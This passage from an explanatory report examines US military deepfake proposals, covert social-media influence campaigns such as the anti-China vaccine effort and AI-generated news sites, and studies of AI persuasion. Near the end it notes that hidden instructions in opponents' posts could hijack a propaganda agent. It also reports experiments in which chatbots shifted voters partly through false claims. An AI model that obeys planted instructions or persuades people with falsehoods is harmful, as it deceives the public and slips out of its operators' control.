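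Tramazzo's test, which restricts when the military may use a deepfake, is unclear in cases like the American fight against the Islamic State, which has gone on for years in several countries. A forged video meant for the group's recruits would circulate among civilians in places at peace. Lohn's test restricts whom the military may deceive. Together, the two tests would allow SOCOM to mislead enemy forces in a war but rule out most of the 2025 agent system.

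### The Brookings proposal for a review before use

Two months before Biddle's first story, Byman and colleagues proposed a "Deepfakes Equities Process", in which officials from a wide range of agencies would weigh a deepfake's benefits against its risks before anyone used it. They expected security officials to use deepfakes despite criticism, because forging orders or discrediting a commander could be so useful in a conflict.

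Their model was the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the US government uses to decide whether to exploit a newly discovered software flaw or disclose it so the maker can fix it. In both cases, one agency benefits from secrecy while others are harmed by it, which is the conflict of duties Byman described. The report also proposed a code of conduct for democratic governments. Meserole's position was therefore less absolute than the line about fighting fire with fire suggests. He also told The Intercept that any deepfakes used in targeted operations should be "subject to review and oversight".

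The proposal is limited to "high-profile targets", and its process would suit a forged video of a president or general. It is much less suited to JSOC's invented people, who have no public profile. A committee also could not review each reply from a system that answers posts in real time; at most, it could approve a whole campaign in advance. There is no public sign that the government has adopted the idea.

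### How other outlets covered the story

Follow-up coverage of the 2023 story varied a lot in quality. Marcus, writing for The Independent, mostly repeated it and added some background on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Biometric Update's *US military group wants weaponized deepfakes, better biometric tools* drew on the document itself and reported details that Biddle had not covered, including requests for long-range fingerprint capture and rapid handheld DNA collection.

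Biometric Update also asked whether some military deepfakes would be perfidy, a war crime in which fighters abuse the protections of the law of war, for example by pretending to surrender or to be civilians. It suggested that the Zelenskyy video might qualify. This seems doubtful, because the video gave Ukrainian soldiers a false order without claiming protection for Russian troops, which is closer to the ordinary deception that the law permits. A deepfake of a unit offering to surrender, made to lure its enemy into an ambush, would be a much clearer case.

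The Decoder's headline, *Deepfakes to be used by US military for propaganda*, presented the request as a programme, and a subheading said that the US military "uses" the technology. The article itself reported only that SOCOM was seeking it, and quoted the limit to "peer/near-peer environments", which Biddle had left out. Some of the exaggeration came from The Intercept, whose story opened by claiming that SOCOM was "gearing up to conduct" deepfake campaigns, which a request for proposals can't show.

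### Congress and Admiral Bradley's warning

No member of Congress is known to have responded publicly to any of the three stories. Congress has legislated on deepfakes, but mainly as a foreign threat. In the defence act for fiscal year 2020, it ordered a study of foreigners' use of deepfakes as weapons, set up a competition for detection tools, and required the intelligence agencies to report foreign deepfakes aimed at US elections. LawAI, a legal research group, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026 and considers those on advanced AI and the assessment of models the most notable. The GAO review of Responsible AI began with a request in a Senate committee report, but the review covered military AI in general.

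SOCOM's commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, discussed deepfakes again in August 2026, when he warned a special operations conference in Honolulu about their use by hostile actors. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reported that Bradley was concerned these actors were using simple AI tools to undermine military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. Bradley said the resulting doubt would make it harder for the United States to unite people against an attack. He said his own staff had played pranks with AI, and that anyone outside the "inside crew" probably couldn't have told the results from the real thing.

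A former State Department intelligence official told Defense One that the government had given up much of its ability to spot foreign influence campaigns. The official pointed to the loss of the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the intelligence director's Foreign Malign Influence Center, and said, "we are largely flying blind".

Bradley wanted to respond by exposing hostile behaviour "for exactly what it is", early and credibly. That works only if foreign audiences trust American evidence, and Meserole and Tramazzo had both warned that American deepfakes would reduce that trust.

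## What US military influence campaigns have done online, and how well they worked

The US military has used AI in its online messaging, mostly for simple tasks. Researchers and reporters have found AI-generated profile pictures, illustrations, article text and what is probably an artificial newsreader in campaigns linked to American forces. Nobody has reported that these campaigns used deepfakes of real people or AI agents that argue with the public on their own.

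### Fake people in the Middle East and Central Asia

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed two overlapping sets of accounts for manipulating their platforms. They gave data on the accounts to Graphika, a network analysis company, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group. Their joint report, *Unheard Voice* (2022), examines almost five years of covert campaigns that promoted the United States and attacked Russia, China and Iran.

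The operators invented people, including teachers and political analysts, and set up sham news outlets. Ten of the accounts posed as media covering Central Asia. One outlet copied stories from the BBC's Russian service with small changes, and others posted word-for-word translations of US embassy press releases. Accounts in three of the four regional groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, which suggests that software was publishing the posts.

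Some of the faces probably came from a generative adversarial network, the same type of program as StyleGAN. The researchers laid one profile picture over two sample faces from such a program and found that the eyes lined up. Other operators used photographs of real people, including a Puerto Rican actor. The accounts with generated faces were basic AI personas that had a still portrait but lacked the video, backgrounds and sound that JSOC wanted in 2024.

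Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory did not say who was responsible. Twitter gave the accounts' "presumptive countries of origin" as the United States and Britain, while Meta named only the United States. Neither company shared its technical evidence. The researchers also had some clues, such as fake personas that posted links to news sites that named CENTCOM as their sponsor.

Stronger evidence came that December from Twitter's internal emails. Fang described them in *How Twitter Aided the Pentagon's Covert Online Propaganda Campaign*, first published by The Intercept. He reported that in July 2017 an official working with CENTCOM sent Twitter a list of 52 Arabic-language accounts and asked the company to "whitelist" them because its systems seemed to be treating some as bots. The same day, Twitter staff applied a special tag that gave the accounts the advantages of verification,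 including protection from the spam filters, without the visible badge.

The official had promised that all the accounts would be openly American, but several later deleted their disclosures and posed as ordinary users. One of these, @mktashif, had named CENTCOM in its profile. It then described itself as a source "dedicated to serving Iraqis and Arabs" and used a new photograph, which the Stanford researchers identified as a likely deepfake. This is the most direct public evidence that a US military account used an AI-generated face.

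Twitter's lawyers and executives were discussing the military's undeclared accounts by 2020, but many of them stayed online until a mass suspension in May 2022. JSOC later asked for personas that could pass platforms' automated checks, but Twitter had exempted these accounts from some of those checks. Fang had only three days of access, with a lawyer running the searches, so there may have been other requests he did not see.

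### The campaign against China's vaccines

Some of the accounts in the Stanford study had also taken part in a campaign against Chinese Covid vaccines. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) traced the campaign to spring 2020, when China was offering medical aid to the Philippines and Chinese officials were suggesting, without evidence, that an American service member had brought the virus to Wuhan. General Jonathan Braga, who commanded US special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed for a response. At least six senior State Department officials objected, but the Pentagon overrode them.

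Soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida, posed as Filipinos on social media and told people that Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines were fake or untrustworthy. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that matched descriptions from former military officials. CENTCOM ran its own version for Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East, claiming that Sinovac's vaccine contained pork gelatin, which the company denied.

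A senior Defense Department official acknowledged that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine. X had also used internet addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 fake accounts to CENTCOM and its contractors. This evidence makes the campaign the best-attributed of the covert operations, and it was also the one with the most obvious potential to cause deaths. Reuters did not report any use of AI in the campaign, which needed only people using false names.

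Nobody knows whether the anti-vaccine campaign cost lives. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Rodrigo Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused. But many Filipinos had distrusted vaccines since a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016, so the low rate is not evidence that the campaign worked. The White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messaging in spring 2021, although other deceptive posts about Covid continued into the summer.

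### The Pentagon review

According to Reuters, Facebook's complaints to the Pentagon and then to the White House led to an internal review in late 2021, which intensified after the Stanford study. In September 2022 Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, told commands that ran online psychological operations to give a full account of them within weeks, according to The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare*, which drew on a Washington Post story. Pentagon spokesman Pat Ryder confirmed the review but neither confirmed nor denied that the military had run the accounts, Malay Mail (2022) reported.

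Public information about the review's findings comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. The review faulted the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from, and military leaders for not keeping enough control over contractors. It also found messaging that was "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective.

The contractor was criticized for poor concealment rather than for deception, and more convincing personas would fix that problem. There is no evidence that this finding prompted JSOC's request.

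The Pentagon also withdrew parts of a secret 2019 order that had let commanders bypass US ambassadors, and it restricted operations aimed at "broad population messaging". If that restriction is still in force, it could limit what SOCOM does with a system designed to model and influence whole societies. In February 2024, General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

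### News sites with small-print disclosures

The campaigns exposed in 2026 relied on websites that disclose their US government funding, but in places that are easy to miss. The approach goes back to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a SOCOM programme from 2008 in which General Dynamics IT ran ten foreign-language news sites. Congress ended its funding in 2014, but several of the sites continued under new names with CENTCOM as their declared sponsor.

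In April 2026, Biddle identified two newer outlets, Al-Fassel in Arabic and Pishtaz News in Farsi, both publishing since 2023. The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* quoted the disclosure on their "About" pages, which mentions funding "from the budget of the United States Government" but not the military. Their Instagram accounts carried no such disclosure.

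Biddle's case for a CENTCOM connection was circumstantial but fairly strong. The disclosure exactly matched the wording on older CENTCOM sites, and the only Instagram account Pishtaz followed was CENTCOM's Farsi account. Many of Al-Fassel's posts on X carried a location tag near CENTCOM's Florida headquarters. CENTCOM did not respond.

An Al-Fassel video from January showed a man in a blue blazer reading the news in Arabic. Two specialists in synthetic media thought AI had probably generated him, one because he rarely blinked and the other because of oddities in his skin, hands and teeth. Even if he was invented, he appeared as a presenter on a branded channel, whereas JSOC's personas were supposed to pass for ordinary internet users.

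In *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026), Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who had co-written the 2022 study, linked the sites to five others through shared code. She also found that General Dynamics IT was buying Google advertisements for all seven. This ties the sites to the contractor but doesn't prove which command gave the orders. She found little sign of fake people promoting the sites, though she could not verify 31 of the 55 bylines.

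The content was slanted but often accurate. One of the seven, Entorno Diario, targeted Latin America until it closed in 2025. About 70 percent of the articles that DiResta recovered from it mentioned China, none of them favourably. She found one major factual error in a sample of 42 articles. Its writers misled readers mainly by choosing facts selectively and implying connections between them. One story linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a nearby hospital, because the ambulance had to travel further. Al-Fassel was less careful, describing Yemen's Houthi movement as "largely disintegrated" the day before the group launched cruise missiles at Israel.

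### La Tilde

The clearest case of US special operations forces using AI for messaging is La Tilde, a Spanish and English site whose development began in early 2026. It mixes personal finance tips with praise for American operations, including the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America*, published in June, cited an unnamed defence official who called the site a messaging platform for Special Operations Command South (SOCSOUTH). When asked, SOCSOUTH's spokesman replied with the text of the site's "About" page, which acknowledges US government funding, and declined to say more.

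US Southern Command said it "does not fund, operate, or have any official association with La Tilde". The denial is hard to interpret because SOCSOUTH belongs to SOCOM but carries out operations under Southern Command. SOCOM could be paying for the site itself, or one of the two accounts could be wrong. The attribution to SOCSOUTH comes from a single anonymous official, although the spokesman did not dispute it.

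There is better evidence that the site used AI. Its image files carry the names of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and Antpack, the Colombian marketing firm that designed the site, and some file names include part of the prompt. One picture shows the White House with columns missing, and a promotional video shows a newspaper with a nonsense headline. Pangram, an AI-detection service, flagged articles in both languages as partly or wholly machine-written, but such services sometimes flag human writing too.

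La Tilde's makers used cheap commercial tools, and no public evidence connects the site to the requests in the three procurement documents. There is also no sign of invented personas. The articles have no bylines, and the photographs with the site's pro-military stories come from an official Pentagon library.

### How many people the campaigns reached

The audience figures vary enormously, largely because of how each campaign was distributed.

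| Campaign | Measured audience | Main means of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts removed in 2022 | On average 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets per tweet; 19% of covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers | Invented people, sham outlets, hashtags |
| Anti-vaccine campaign | Tens of thousands of followers in total; views unknown | Invented people |
| Al-Fassel | About 2,400 followers on X and 7,700 on Instagram; nearly 1.7 million views for one YouTube video | Branded accounts and advertising |
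| Pishtaz News | 132 followers on X and 475 on Instagram | Branded accounts and advertising |
| Entorno Diario | More than 56 million views on X for 227 posts | Apparently paid promotion |
| La Tilde | No published figures | Website still in development |

The fake accounts had a few successes. Two videos from the Central Asian group drew hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook, but one was about a farmer growing fruit in the desert. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data declared a connection to the US military, which suggests that hiding the sponsor gained little. However, these figures cover only accounts that the platforms caught, so they might miss a more skilful operation.

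Entorno Diario's Spanish account averaged nearly 250,000 views a post, while its English version, with similar content, averaged 18. DiResta inferred that the operators had bought the Spanish audience, but X has no searchable archive of advertisements to confirm this. A view also means only that a post appeared on someone's screen.

Some viewers were suspicious. DiResta counted about 31 replies to Entorno Diario's posts in which users asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check a claim. Grok assessed the claims one at a time and, in the replies she read, never identified the sites as American-funded. Across the network, she found only one user who had worked out who was funding it.

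Al-Fassel also reached some expert readers. The Intercept reported that a Swedish defence research agency and an article in the journal *Survival* cited it. A few such citations may be more useful to a propagandist than many purchased views, because later readers see only a footnote in a respectable publication.

Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Atlantic Council, told The Intercept that such sites survive partly because they cost so little. They are a "rounding error" in the defence budget, and commanders can point to them when asked what they are doing about Iranian propaganda.

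### Whether AI makes propaganda more persuasive

Brooking was also sceptical about SOCOM's request for AI agents. "AI tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective," he told The Intercept in 2025, adding that Russia's automated programme was "not very good". He expected planners working on a country they knew little about to rely on an AI model that produced the answers they wanted. That would be a serious flaw in the simulated societies on which SOCOM hoped to test its messages.

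La Tilde supports his point about quality. He called the site "AI all the way down" and told The Intercept that its content was lazy and that the required disclosures made the project "a farce". But he also saw an advantage in being able to create new sites "at the flip of a switch", because a campaign could then change its target much faster. La Tilde already has web addresses for editions in seven countries.

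Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that agents are error-prone and that researchers have shown how easily outsiders can divert them, so a campaign might publish things SOCOM never intended. The system in the 2025 request would be especially exposed because it would read posts by people who oppose it. An opponent could hide instructions in a post, and the agent might follow them.

AI-written propaganda was nearly as persuasive as the original articles in a 2024 study that The Intercept cited from the journal *PNAS Nexus*. Josh Goldstein and colleagues took articles from real foreign propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3, a 2020 language model now several generations out of date, write its own versions. They tested both on 8,221 Americans. About 24 percent of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original and 44 percent of those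 who read GPT-3's version.

More recent studies have found that conversations with chatbots can change which candidate voters prefer (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, *Scaling Laws* podcast, 2026). Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, randomly assigning people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates (Olejnik, *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*). They published the results in *Nature* in December 2025.

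Among 2,306 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by offering relevant factual claims and evidence, some of which were false.

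In *Science* the same month, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported testing 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation was roughly 40 to 50 percent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. SOCOM's known campaigns have mostly published articles and posts, but the agent system it asked for in 2025 would answer people individually, which is closer to what worked best in the experiments. Brooking's judgement therefore fits past campaigns better than the one SOCOM described.

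### From the laboratory to a real audience

The hardest part for US campaigns has been getting an audience, which an experiment provides. Participants are usually paid, and they read the message or talk to the chatbot because that is the task. Online, a post has to reach the right people, and they have to stop and read it among many competing messages. If a chatbot moved everyone who talked to it by four points, but only one person in a hundred talked to it, average opinion in the country would move by 0.04 points.

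The accounts removed in 2022 posted hundreds of thousands of tweets that almost nobody liked. AI makes text easier to produce, but a shortage of text was not what held these accounts back. Entorno Diario apparently paid for its audience, which any advertiser could have done without AI. An AI agent that replies to people already in a discussion might partly solve the problem of finding an audience, but platforms could remove it and people might ignore its replies.

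Researchers have begun to measure the effects of influence campaigns outside the laboratory. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduced a study by Clemson University researchers who followed false Russian stories about Zelenskyy from social media into Google searches. Searches are evidence that a story caught people's attention, which may be all a propagandist wants, but not that anyone believed it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepted that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treated their effect on public opinion as an open question.

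The Pentagon's contractors could test whether their own campaigns change people's minds. Kontur Novosti, the Russian-language site in the network that DiResta traced, aimed its Facebook advertisements at particular regions of Ukraine. The contractors could have withheld the ads from some regions at random and then surveyed people in all of them, but no such test is public.
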